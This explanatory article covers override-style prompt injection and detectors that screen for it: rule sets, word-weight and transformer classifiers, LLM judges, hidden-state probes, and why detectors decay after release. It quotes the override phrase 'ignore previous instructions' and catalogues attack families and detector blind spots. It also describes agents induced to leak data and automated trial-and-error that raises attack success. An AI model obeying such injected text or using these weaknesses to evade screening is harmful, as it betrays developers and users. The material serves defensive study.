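# Override attacks in prompt injection and how detectors are updated after a new attack is disclosed

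## What is an override attack, and what is a detector asked to do?

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The term dates from 2022. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, has put prompt injection first in every edition of its list for language-model applications since 2023 (Damianakis and Psounis, *SoK*, 2026). An override attack is a prompt injection that works by cancelling, replacing or outranking existing instructions, and its best-known wording is "ignore previous instructions". Many companies screen for such text with a detector, which is separate from the main model and scores text for signs of attack. They update the detector as people report new attacks.

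### One stream of text

A chat application usually gives a language model a system prompt, in which the application's developer describes the model's job, and the user's message. Many applications add material they have fetched, such as a web page or an email. *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026) describes how software combines all of this into one continuous block. The software first cuts each message into tokens, the word fragments on which the model operates. It then joins the messages and inserts special control tokens to mark where each one begins and whether it belongs to the system, the user or the assistant (the model's own earlier replies). The model's developer fine-tunes it on many conversations in this format, which teaches it to respond differently to each role.

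*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) represents the model's computation as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the prompt that describes the task, d is the data, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Nothing in this operation stops d from containing an instruction.

SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and it has largely been solved. In that attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets input as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models will ever have such a guarantee. He argues that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so every defence has to add a distinction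 between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further, claiming to prove that perfect prevention is impossible while instructions and data share one internal representation without enforced separation. Even if the proof holds, it does not show what share of attacks an imperfect defence can stop.

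Vendors rank the parts of the stream by authority. Damianakis and Psounis summarize the rankings in several vendors' documents as one set of tiers. The model trainer's hard rules come first, followed by the platform's system prompt, the developer's prompt and the user's message. Tool outputs, retrieved documents, web pages and uploaded files have no authority. Text from a lower tier should not override a higher one, however commanding it sounds.

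Models learn this ranking imperfectly from examples. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured the imperfection in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which marker surrounded the text. Because the text was always the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The classifier gave the passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was still 85% after the whole conversation was relabelled as user text, so the style of the passages had outweighed their label.

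The same measure also predicted how often attacks succeeded, which is stronger evidence than one conversation about gardening. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 prompt injection attempts to get an agent (a model that can act through tools) to send private data to an outsider. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion of roles was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

### Injection and jailbreaking

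In direct injection, the user types the attack. Suppose a bookshop's chatbot is told to discuss only books. A customer types "ignore previous instructions" and asks for a poem about cheese, and the chatbot writes it.

In indirect injection, the attack is in material that the model reads. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The attack reaches the model through the recruiter's ordinary request, even though the candidate has never used the system. The hidden instruction can also arrive in an email, a shared document or the result of a tool call, and Microsoft (2025) stresses that a plain text file is enough. Microsoft (2026) describes a less obvious route, in which the instruction is inside a web address that a summarising tool copies into its prompt along with the article.

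A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, someone using a model with no developer instructions might ask for a crude insult as part of a scene from a play, because the model would decline a plain request. This is not an injection under Damianakis and Psounis's definition, because there are no instructions to override. The cheese poem is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks the bookshop's rule without bypassing any safety training. An attack is both when a user overrides a developer's instructions to get forbidden content.

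People have confused prompt injection with jailbreaking for years. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. Microsoft's naming shows traces of the same confusion. Its detector for attacks typed by users was once called "Jailbreak risk detection", and in the sample response Microsoft publishes, the detector's verdict is still in a field named "jailbreak". The distinction matters when reading test results because a detection rate measured on jailbreaks may not hold for injections.

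### The families of override attack

"Behavioural override" is a descriptive label and not a standard category. Published schemes file much the same attack in different places:

- *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) has "Instruction Override" as a sub-class of direct injection.
- *AttackEval* (2026) puts "Direct Override" among the syntactic attacks, which work on the surface form of the text.
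- Microsoft lists "Direct Prompt Override" as one of three kinds of prompt abuse, next to indirect injection and attempts to extract sensitive data.
- Damianakis and Psounis make override one technique out of 34. They also report that the schemes of the main standards and industry bodies share little beyond the split between direct and indirect.

Sorting attacks by mechanism is more reliable. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, the documentation for a detector in its Azure cloud, lists four categories of attack that a user might type, and these match the main families well.

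In **explicit cancellation**, the attacker tells the model to ignore, forget or disregard its rules, instructions or the earlier conversation, or asks for a new assistant that has no rules. Microsoft categorizes this as an "attempt to change system rules". The attack exploits the instruction-following that developers train into models. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* also points to models' tendency to follow the most recent command.

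Some attacks give the model a **replacement persona**. Microsoft uses the term "role-play" for prompts that tell the model to act as another character without the existing limits. The developer's rules stay in place but appear not to apply to the new character. These attacks are hard to separate from cancellation, since asking for an "assistant without rules" is close to asking for a "persona without limitations".

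**Invented turns and markers.** The attacker writes a fake exchange, which Microsoft calls a "conversation mockup", inside a single message. Damianakis and Psounis define the category more broadly, including fake role labels and fake tool results. All of these use the format of the conversation to make the attacker's text look authoritative.

**Encoded instructions.** The attacker writes the instruction in a cipher, with altered characters or in some other disguise. This makes the instruction harder to inspect while the model can still read it, but the encoding doesn't override anything by itself. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 injection templates from thirteen benchmarks. Obfuscation, their broader class for such disguises, appeared in 252 templates, and all but four of those also used another technique.

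In a **claimed authority** attack, the attacker poses as someone such as the user's boss or the system's administrator. Microsoft's list has no category for this. Damianakis and Psounis classify a claim made in prose as social engineering and the same claim made through a fake system label as structural spoofing. This distinction helps detector builders because a fake label leaves odd formatting to look for, while a claim in prose can read like an ordinary office email.

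Real attacks mix these. The median template in the same collection used two of Damianakis and Psounis's six broad classes, and only 38.3% of templates used just one. A language model assigned the labels, which could make them unreliable, but on a sample of 300 they agreed closely with labels the first author assigned blind.

### Technique and aim

Microsoft has ten categories for attacks hidden in documents. Four are the same as its categories for user prompts. The other six are based on what the attacker wants: manipulated content, access to infrastructure, information gathering, loss of availability, fraud and malware. An email that cancels an assistant's instructions to steal a password therefore belongs in at least two categories, one for its method and one for its purpose.

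The security company HiddenLayer designed its Adversarial Prompt Engineering (APE) taxonomy to separate an attacker's method from their purpose. Lu (2026) explains in *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy* that an analyst can observe the prompt and what the system did next, but can only infer the attacker's intent. The words "ignore previous instructions" might begin an attempt to expose a system prompt, trigger an unauthorised tool call or run up someone's bill, and each calls for a different remedy. HiddenLayer's first list of objectives blurred this separation by including the evasion of input and output filters, which is usually a step towards another goal. The June 2026 revision groups objectives by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. According to HiddenLayer's *About the APE Taxonomy*, analysts tag the observable technique first and infer an objective only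 when the context supports one.

When updating a detector, it is natural to label attacks by technique, because an input detector receives only the text, not what happened afterwards. An attack family is a group of attacks that share a mechanism, whatever their wording. A variant is a reworded, translated or reformatted member of a known family. David C warns against blocking known phrases because attackers can rephrase them endlessly. Damianakis and Psounis put the number of possible fifty-token strings at about 10^250, so listing every attack is impractical. The boundary of a family is a matter of judgement. For example, a translated cancellation attack is a variant of the original, but Damianakis and Psounis would also label it as obfuscation.

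### Where a detector sits and what follows a flag

Detectors range from hand-written rules through trained classifiers to a second language model acting as judge. Any of them can stand at several places in an application. In Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, Microsoft offers four:

- user input;
- the tool call, meaning the action and data that an agent proposes to send to a tool;
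- the tool response, which is what comes back;
- the final output.

The shield for user attacks scans user input, and the shield for document attacks scans both user input and tool responses. Retrieved documents that the application pastes into a prompt need more care, since they may look like part of the user's message. Microsoft advises developers to mark off the parts of a prompt because its guardrails work better when the parts are clearly separated.

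A detector's task depends on where it runs. A retrieved document has no authority, so any instruction in it that addresses the model is suspect. Users are entitled to give instructions, so a detector on user input has to separate the permitted ones from the overriding ones. This can be hard. In Yeung's example, a developer forbids questions about a certain bank, the user tells the model to answer them anyway, and it does. The user's message contains nothing alarming and is an override only because of what the system prompt says, which a detector that scores the message alone has no access to. Checks on tool calls and outputs instead examine what the model is about to do or say.

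When a detector flags text, the application can either annotate it, which records the detection and lets the text through to the model, or annotate and block it. Microsoft returns two true-or-false values with each request, "detected" and "filtered", so a customer can see which attacks were detected but not blocked. For agents, blocking is the only option. Customers who get too many false alarms can switch from blocking to annotating, or exempt trusted sources from document scanning, but both changes reduce protection.

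### Scores, thresholds and coverage

A detector that returns true or false usually computes a score first, then flags the input as an attack if the score is above a set threshold. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. The scores below are invented to show how these measures relate.

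| Input | Attack? | Score | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page that cancels the assistant's instructions | Yes | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| Message claiming to come from the administrator | Yes | 0.91 | Yes | Yes |
| Message assigning a persona without rules | Yes | 0.74 | Yes | Yes |
| Security newsletter quoting "ignore previous instructions" | No | 0.68 | Yes | No |
| Email containing an invented conversation turn | Yes | 0.62 | Yes | No |
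| User asking to drop the last question and start again | No | 0.35 | No | No |
| Document with an encoded instruction | Yes | 0.18 | No | No |
| Request for a soup recipe | No | 0.12 | No | No |
| Notes from a meeting | No | 0.07 | No | No |
| Question about the weather | No | 0.03 | No | No |

At a threshold of 0.5 the detector flags four of the five attacks and one of the five harmless inputs, a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 spares the newsletter and loses the invented turn, so the rates fall to 60% and zero. Catching the encoded instruction would take a threshold below 0.18, at which two of the five harmless inputs set off the alarm as well. (Where attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than catches.)

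AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and 0.5 is chance while 1 is perfect. Five attacks and five harmless inputs make 25 pairs, and if the attack scores higher in 22 of them, the AUC is 0.88. That figure describes only how the detector ranks these ten inputs, so a customer can't use it to work out how many attacks will get through at the threshold in use.

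Disclosure is the report of a new attack, either privately to the affected developer or publicly. A deployed detector has coverage of a family of attacks when it catches a stated share of them at a stated false-positive rate. Coverage lag is the time from disclosure until the version a given customer is running has coverage. Both figures are needed because the share caught depends on the false-positive rate. The detector in the table catches 80% of the attacks for a customer who tolerates a 20% false-positive rate and 60% for one who tolerates no false positives. It misses the only encoded instruction at either setting.

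Coverage also depends on the test examples. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on 18 datasets that mixed prompt injections, jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests and harmless text. On fresh examples from the same datasets, a classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin tested on each dataset in turn after training on the other 17, the pooled AUC was 0.912. These AUCs mean that a harmless input was scored as more suspicious than an attack in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs on familiar datasets and about 88 of every 1,000 on unfamiliar ones.

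## How do rules, classifiers and language-model judges recognise an override?

A detector may score text by checking it for fixed phrases, comparing it with known attacks, counting how often each word appears, having another language model judge it, or examining the internal state of the model being protected. The choice of method affects which overrides the detector can catch and how much work it takes to cover a new one.

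### Hand-written rules

A text rule is a pattern that either matches the input or doesn't. Developers usually write it as a regular expression, a compact notation for describing strings. PromptShield's *Injection Pattern Detector*, the documentation for a small text scanner, describes a very simple set of rules. The scanner has four, which look for text that cancels earlier instructions, asks for the system prompt, switches off guardrails or overrides the system's instructions. It checks each rule against the original line and a lower-case copy without punctuation or spaces, so odd spacing doesn't hide a phrase. It doesn't interpret intent or context.

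Rules can also carry weights. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) gives a full set. An attempt to cancel earlier instructions adds 3.6 to the score, a fake system or developer label adds 3.1, and encoding or other disguise adds 2.8. Cancellation and disguise together add another 2.0, so a prompt that cancelled the model's instructions and asked for encoded output scored 3.6 + 2.8 + 2.0 = 8.4. Other rules subtract points when the text seems to be about research, homework or prompt injection as a topic, but only if no override rule has fired. A security newsletter that quotes "ignore previous instructions" therefore has no points subtracted, because the quotation fires the override rule.

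To update a detector like this, someone writes a new pattern, checks it against harmless text and ships it. This is often a small job, and it suits a point fix, a narrow change that blocks one known attack without retraining. But each rewording or translation may need its own pattern, so the work adds up. Akinrele and Gowda's rules already include separate German versions of several overrides.

### One example, scored two ways

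An example of an explicit override is "ignore previous instructions". A paraphrase of it might keep the word "instructions" and replace the other two words with synonyms. A harmless office email can contain all three words: "Please ignore my previous email, the instructions are attached."

A rule that looks for the exact phrase matches the explicit override but misses the paraphrase, which contains neither "ignore" nor "previous". It correctly passes the email, where the three words aren't next to each other. If the rule allowed other words in between, it would flag the email and still miss the paraphrase.

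A word-weight model instead gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words present and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The usual method is logistic regression:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here xᵢ is 1 if word i is in the text and 0 if it isn't, wᵢ is that word's weight, b is a starting value and p is the score. Training adjusts b and the weights until texts labelled as attacks tend to score high and those labelled harmless tend to score low. Real systems often replace the ones and zeros with TF-IDF values, which are higher for words that are frequent in the text but rare in other texts. The weights below are invented, and any word not listed has a weight of zero.

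| Term | Weight | Explicit override | Paraphrase | Harmless email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value b | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| "ignore" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| "previous" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| "instructions" | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Synonym for "ignore" | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Synonym for "previous" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "please" | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| "email" | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
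| "attached" | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| **Total z** | | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| **Score p** | | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| **Exact-phrase rule** | | Match | No match | No match |

At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags all three sentences. It flags the paraphrase because both synonyms appeared in other attacks during training. It flags the email because it ignores word order, and the office vocabulary isn't enough to offset the three suspicious words. A threshold of 0.7 would separate the attack and its paraphrase from the email. But a paraphrase made entirely of words missing from the training data would get only the starting value, which gives a score of 0.05, too low for any practical threshold to catch. Akinrele and Gowda's model also counts pairs of adjacent words, which helps with the email because "previous instructions" occurs as a pair only in the attack.

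Retraining can change every weight. Suppose a developer adds more harmless emails to the training data and the weight of "ignore" falls to 1.4. The office email's score drops to 0.45, below the threshold of 0.5, but the explicit override's score also drops, from 0.82 to 0.71.

### Similarity to stored attacks

Another option is to compare each input with a store of known attacks. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026), which tested jailbreaks, the store holds 13,811 English prompts, each represented by 1,024 numbers. The score of an input x is its similarity to the closest entry:

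s(x) = maxᵢ cos(f(x), cᵢ)

Here f(x) is the embedding of the input, cᵢ is the embedding of stored prompt i, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. On validation data, the chosen threshold catches the most attacks while flagging at most 1% of harmless prompts.

An update means embedding the new attack and adding it to the store. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) points out that this requires no retraining. Rebuff, an early prototype that combined rules, a language-model judge and a store of past attacks, could partly automate these updates. It put a marker called a canary token in the prompt and could store the embedding of an input that made the marker leak.

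The formula takes a maximum, so a new entry can raise an input's score but never lower it. At a fixed threshold, the detector still flags every attack it caught before, along with every harmless text it wrongly flagged. Adding an entry therefore has little downside, but a developer still has to check whether harmless texts are close to the new entry.

### What two extra detectors added to 26 rules

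*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), first released in April and revised in July, measured how well rules work alone and with two additions. The baseline was 26 text-rule detectors from an open-source library that Munirathinam maintains.

One addition, the alignment detector, combines rules with a store of attacks. It compares the input word by word with 187 known attack sequences, using an algorithm that biologists developed to find related stretches in two sequences. An exact match earns 3 points, a synonym from one of 15 hand-made groups earns 2, and a mismatch or a gap loses 1. Suppose the final score is the points earned divided by the maximum, and the synonym groups cover both substitutions in the paraphrase above. The paraphrase then earns 7 of 9 points, or 0.78, which exceeds the detector's threshold of 0.6. The office email earns 9 points for its three matching words and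 loses 3 for the words in between, which gives 0.67, so the detector would flag it too.

The other addition, the style detector, looks for signs of a second author. It moves a fifty-token window through a document, computes nine measures of style at each step (such as sentence length and the share of capital letters) and flags abrupt changes. It returns no result for texts under a hundred tokens.

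The table shows the results for the rules alone and with the alignment detector.

| Dataset | Attacks / harmless | Detection rate, rules | Detection rate, with alignment | False-positive rate, rules | False-positive rate, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (injections, many paraphrased) | 60 / 56 | 1.7% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMail-Inject (injections in emails) | 1,000 / 0 | 97.8% | 98.0% | n/a | n/a |
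| AgentDojo (injections against agents) | 35 / 97 | 48.6% | 51.4% | 11.3% | 14.4% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks for agents) | 176 / 176 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| NotInject (harmless prompts with trigger words) | 0 / 339 | n/a | n/a | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| Synthetic business documents with injections | 30 / 50 | 80.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The style detector changed only the last row, where it also raised the detection rate to 100% without false alarms. Using the style detector and alignment together gave the same figures as alignment alone.

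The same 26 rules caught 978 of 1,000 attacks in LLMail-Inject but only one of 60 in deepset. Munirathinam attributes the difference to wording, since LLMail-Inject contains many direct overrides and deepset many paraphrases. A rule set's detection rate therefore depends heavily on how closely the test attacks match the phrases its author had in mind. Alignment caught 13 more attacks in deepset but still missed 46. On NotInject it added ten false alarms, which Munirathinam blames on overly permissive synonym groups. The AgentHarm result provides little evidence about overrides because that dataset tests harmful requests, not injections.

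Munirathinam acknowledges that the perfect scores on synthetic documents are weak evidence, because the person who wrote the documents knew what the detectors measured. A later test used 50 new documents, 30 of which contained injections in the same conversational tone as the surrounding text. The style detector alone caught none of the 30. The rules and both additions together caught 22, but they found only three of the six instruction overrides. They also raised false alarms on two of the 20 harmless documents.

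Munirathinam also ran the rules alone on 8,276 attacks from three academic benchmarks. The rules caught about 92% of explicit overrides on average, but only about 37% of indirect injections that looked like ordinary requests and contained no override keywords.

### Small trained classifiers

The word-weight model is the simplest of the trained classifiers. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) used fragments of three to five characters instead of whole words, because fragments often remain intact when an attacker breaks up words to disguise them. Meta's Prompt Guard models are small transformers, neural networks that represent each token in the context of the others, so they can take word order into account. According to *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Prompt Guard 2 targets explicit techniques such as instruction overrides, role reassignment and imitation of special formatting, in both user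 inputs and tool outputs. The paper calls all of these "jailbreaks".

Corll compared three detectors on 248 prompt injections and 276 harmless texts. A set of 75 text rules caught 14.1% of the attacks. The character-fragment model caught 96.0% with a false-positive rate of 11.2%, and the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 44.4% with a false-positive rate of 5.1%. The fragment model usually took well under a millisecond, while Prompt Guard 2 took a median of 49 milliseconds. Corll had trained the fragment model on data sorted by the same scheme as the test set but used Prompt Guard 2 as Meta supplied it, so the results don't show that simple models beat transformers. The fragment model also flagged 51.9% of a separate collection of harmless security documents, many of which quote attacks, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%.

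Akinrele and Gowda's comparison is fairer because they trained their models on the same 694 examples, a mixture of injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and harmless text. On new examples from the same sources, with a false-positive rate of at most 1%, the word-weight model caught 28% of attacks, logistic regression on embeddings caught 51%, and two fine-tuned transformers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, caught 55% and 74%. Each test set had only 40 harmless texts, so the 1% limit allowed no false alarms and the figures varied widely between runs. The ranking also changed with the data, and the word-weight model had the best overall balance of errors on injections mixed with harmless prompts that sounded like attacks.

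A high score can also come from an easy dataset. In *Guarding LLMs With a Layered Prompt Injection Representation*, Kongmanee and Thanapattheerakul compressed each prompt's TF-IDF values into two numbers and still reached an F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) of about 0.96. One explanation they offer is that the attacks in their dataset lacked variety.

To update a trained classifier, a developer collects new attacks and comparable harmless texts, labels them, retrains the model, chooses a threshold and tests the result. Retraining can take little computing. Akinrele and Gowda could rerun their whole experiment on a laptop in about 40 minutes. Finding suitable data takes more effort. Corll reviewed 444 Russian texts to fill gaps in the training set and found only two marginal examples for one attack family. Corll also found that the training data for an early baseline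 contained nearly a fifth of its test set, which would have made that baseline look far better than it was.

### A language model as judge

A developer can also use a general-purpose language model as a judge, asking it whether an input is an attack. The judge can recognise a paraphrased attack by its meaning, even if none of its words appear on a list. However, the judge has to process the attacker's text, so it could follow the injected instructions.

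Wu and Maslowski (2025) designed *CourtGuard* to reduce a judge's false alarms. One model argues that the input is a prompt injection, another argues that it is harmless, and a third reads both arguments and gives a verdict. Wu and Maslowski compared this arrangement with a single judge, using three models small enough to run on a local computer. They tested 5,000 indirect injections from LLMail-Inject and 330 harmless prompts from NotInject.

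| Model | Injections caught, single judge | Injections caught, CourtGuard | Harmless prompts flagged, single judge | Harmless prompts flagged, CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

With Llama, CourtGuard's detection rate was 45 percentage points lower than the single judge's, while its false-alarm rate was only about four points lower, which makes it the worse choice for most purposes. Phi was the only model that caught more attacks with CourtGuard, and it still missed about three in four. The choice of model mattered more than the use of CourtGuard, since the single judge's detection rate ranged from 17.4% to 95.7% across models with the same prompt.

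Wu and Maslowski also used a Qualifire dataset of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. CourtGuard flagged fewer harmless prompts than the single judge did with all three models, but it also caught fewer jailbreaks. How many fewer is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting detection rates (64.7% and 83.1% for CourtGuard with Gemma). Wu and Maslowski conclude that the single judge is the better detector overall.

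Updating a judge means revising its prompt, perhaps by adding a description or an example of the new attack. Wu and Maslowski refined their prompts on 19 examples, keeping small changes that improved Gemma's results, and then used the same prompts for Llama and Phi. The edit is quick, but a new sentence can affect verdicts on unrelated inputs, so most of the work is testing. Changing the model requires another full test. Judges are also slow, taking up to several seconds per input on a local machine.

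Developers can fine-tune a language model to detect overrides, in which case an update again involves retraining. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), a small tuned model received the user's question along with the retrieved text. On 659 records, it caught 99.4% of injections and flagged 2.6% of the harmless records. The original Prompt Guard, which scored the text without the question, caught 90.0% of injections but flagged 69.0% of the harmless records. Much of the harmless material was documentation and how-to text, which is full of commands. These results are for the paper's own system on its own test set, but they suggest that including the user's question helps a detector distinguish harmless instructions from attacks.

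### Reading the main model's internal state

For every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) gives the probe's formula as z = wᵀh + b, which is the word-weight formula with the hidden state h in place of the word indicators.

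*PIShield* (2025) uses the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which depends on the whole prompt. If the main model is closed, a smaller open model can process the same text and supply the hidden state. Attention Tracker instead measures attention, which is how strongly the model draws on each part of its input. Its score rises as attention to the trusted instruction falls.

Attention Tracker and PIShield respond to different things, as Gupta and Tembey (2026) showed in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* They tested adapted versions of both on two open models, with 2,000 prompt injections and 1,000 harmless inputs for each model, and separated the attacks that the model followed from those it didn't. On Qwen, Attention Tracker had an AUC of 0.949 for successful attacks and 0.691 for failed ones, while PIShield had 0.637 and 0.898. The differences were in the same direction on Gemma.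 Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model must draw on the injected text to follow it, and attention measures this. PIShield is trained only to detect whether an injection is present. A detector of that sort can do well on a test in which most attacks fail and still miss many successful attacks.

To update Attention Tracker, a developer would reselect which of the model's attention components to monitor. Updating a probe means retraining it, which requires hidden states from many examples even though the probe is tiny. Replacing the main model means training a new probe. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, collected about 23,000 agent runs for each of six open models. They report that Anthropic already runs such probes on tool outputs in many of its products. A probe can serve as a first filter that takes little compute and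 sends suspicious text to a slower check, so each false alarm triggers an extra check.

Kale and Vishwanath found that the standard test for these probes is too easy. Its harmless examples come from other moments in the same attacked conversations, and a classifier given only seven numbers describing position and text length reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. They then removed the injection from each conversation without changing anything else. A typical probe still flagged 80% of these harmless versions, and it flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. After Kale and Vishwanath added such cases to the training data and refitted the probe with a slightly different recipe, those rates fell to 17% and 11%.

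In applications absent from the training data, the retrained probe also raised few false alarms, but at the default threshold it flagged only 58% of attacks without special formatting, compared with 95% for the original probe. The retrained probe was better at ranking those attacks above their harmless versions, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.78. However, its scores were lower overall in the new applications, so many of the attacks fell below the default threshold.

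## Why does a detector get worse after it is released?

A trained classifier's error rates can rise after release because the text it receives changes. Its weights and threshold stay the same until someone updates them, so any given text gets the same score a year later as on the first day. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between a detector's training data and the data it receives in use.

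### What changes around the detector

Attackers move to families of attack that still work. Someone whose cancellation attack fails can try a fake conversation or a claim of authority, then share whatever succeeds. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes how successful jailbreaks changed as companies trained their models to resist the known ones.

An application may also start to feed the detector new material, such as web pages, files and tool outputs in a chatbot that once read only typed messages. A change of format can matter too. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converted web pages containing prompt injections from HTML to Markdown (plain text with light formatting marks) and other formats, and checked that each injection survived. The paper's own small text detector, trained on both formats, flagged 1.35% of harmless pages in HTML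 and 7.40% in Markdown. Markdown lowered the detection rate by 14 to 16 percentage points for role manipulation and two other attack families, but by only about four points for explicit "ignore previous instructions" attacks. Switching a browsing agent to Markdown can therefore change a detector's error rates even if the detector stays the same.

Harmless traffic changes too. Users ask for different things as they learn what an application can do, and a company might start using a general assistant to read software manuals, which are full of commands. At first, these changes cause more false alarms. If the developer raises the threshold to get rid of them, the detector also catches fewer attacks.

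Distribution shift, a change in the data a model receives, can happen without an attacker. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how neural networks cope with change over time, warns that a model can do well on test data from its training period but fail on later data. For example, a model that sorts news articles may get worse as the news changes, but its errors don't cause those changes. Attackers, however, drop what fails and repeat what succeeds, so new attacks accumulate where the defence is weakest.

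Chen and colleagues measured how much this selection can raise an attack's success rate. They gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, with feedback after every failure. The original injections had succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model under attack, and revision raised this to between 31% and 95%. The targets were agents, not detectors, but an attacker can use the same trial and error against any defence that reveals whether an attempt worked.

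### The overall miss rate

The miss rate is the share of attacks that a detector fails to flag. For a mixture of families, the overall miss rate is

M = s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + … + sₙmₙ

where sᵢ is family i's share of all attacks and mᵢ is the detector's miss rate on that family. In the invented example below, a detector misses 2% of attacks from old families and 60% from a new one.

| New family's share of attacks | Contribution of old families | Contribution of new family | Overall miss rate |
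|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 × 2% = 1.9% | 0.05 × 60% = 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 0.80 × 2% = 1.6% | 0.20 × 60% = 12.0% | 13.6% |
| 40% | 0.60 × 2% = 1.2% | 0.40 × 60% = 24.0% | 25.2% |

The overall miss rate rises from 4.9% to 25.2%, even though the detector has not changed and still catches each family at the same rate. In practice, the miss rates for individual families can also rise, for example when attackers find variants that score lower or when the application adopts a new format. An update can lower the miss rate for a family, but attackers decide how often to use that family.

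A team that studies only the detector's alerts will think the new attack family is about half as common as it is. In the last row, the detector flags 588 of the 600 old attacks and 160 of the 400 new ones, so the new family makes up 40% of the attacks but only 21% of the correct alerts.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

The most direct evidence of decay comes from Piet and colleagues, although they tested jailbreaks rather than prompt injections. Their data, from February to December 2023, contain about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. They included only jailbreaks that were written by people, fit in a single message, and can be combined with any harmful request.

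Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site, which gave them 76 distinct jailbreaks and their vote histories. They dated each jailbreak to the day it gained the most votes. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random. About half the draws favoured jailbreaks with many votes, to imitate novices, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate people who follow the latest attacks. This produced 3,000 dated examples, so most of the timeline is a simulation based on votes, not a record of actual use.

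Another 900 or so jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub, a collection of date-stamped forum posts. Its labels were too unreliable for training a detector, so the researchers checked and relabelled the posts largely by hand. They added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising requests. The harmless prompts were real messages to a chatbot from the same ten months.

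The detector was a fine-tuned language model with three billion parameters. Piet and colleagues trained it on the first month of data and compared three ways of running it afterwards.

| Treatment after the first month | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly retraining on correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
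| Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting of 0.1% false positives, the fixed detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks and the retrained ones missed 0.3%. The fixed detector's miss rate, averaged over 28-day windows, also rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Its overall figures are uncertain by about two percentage points either way, which could account for the gap between 98.0% and 99.8% but not the larger gap at the stricter setting.

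The last row of the table is surprising because nobody labelled any data after the first month. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers added them to the training data as if those labels were correct. They then trained the next week's detector on everything collected so far.

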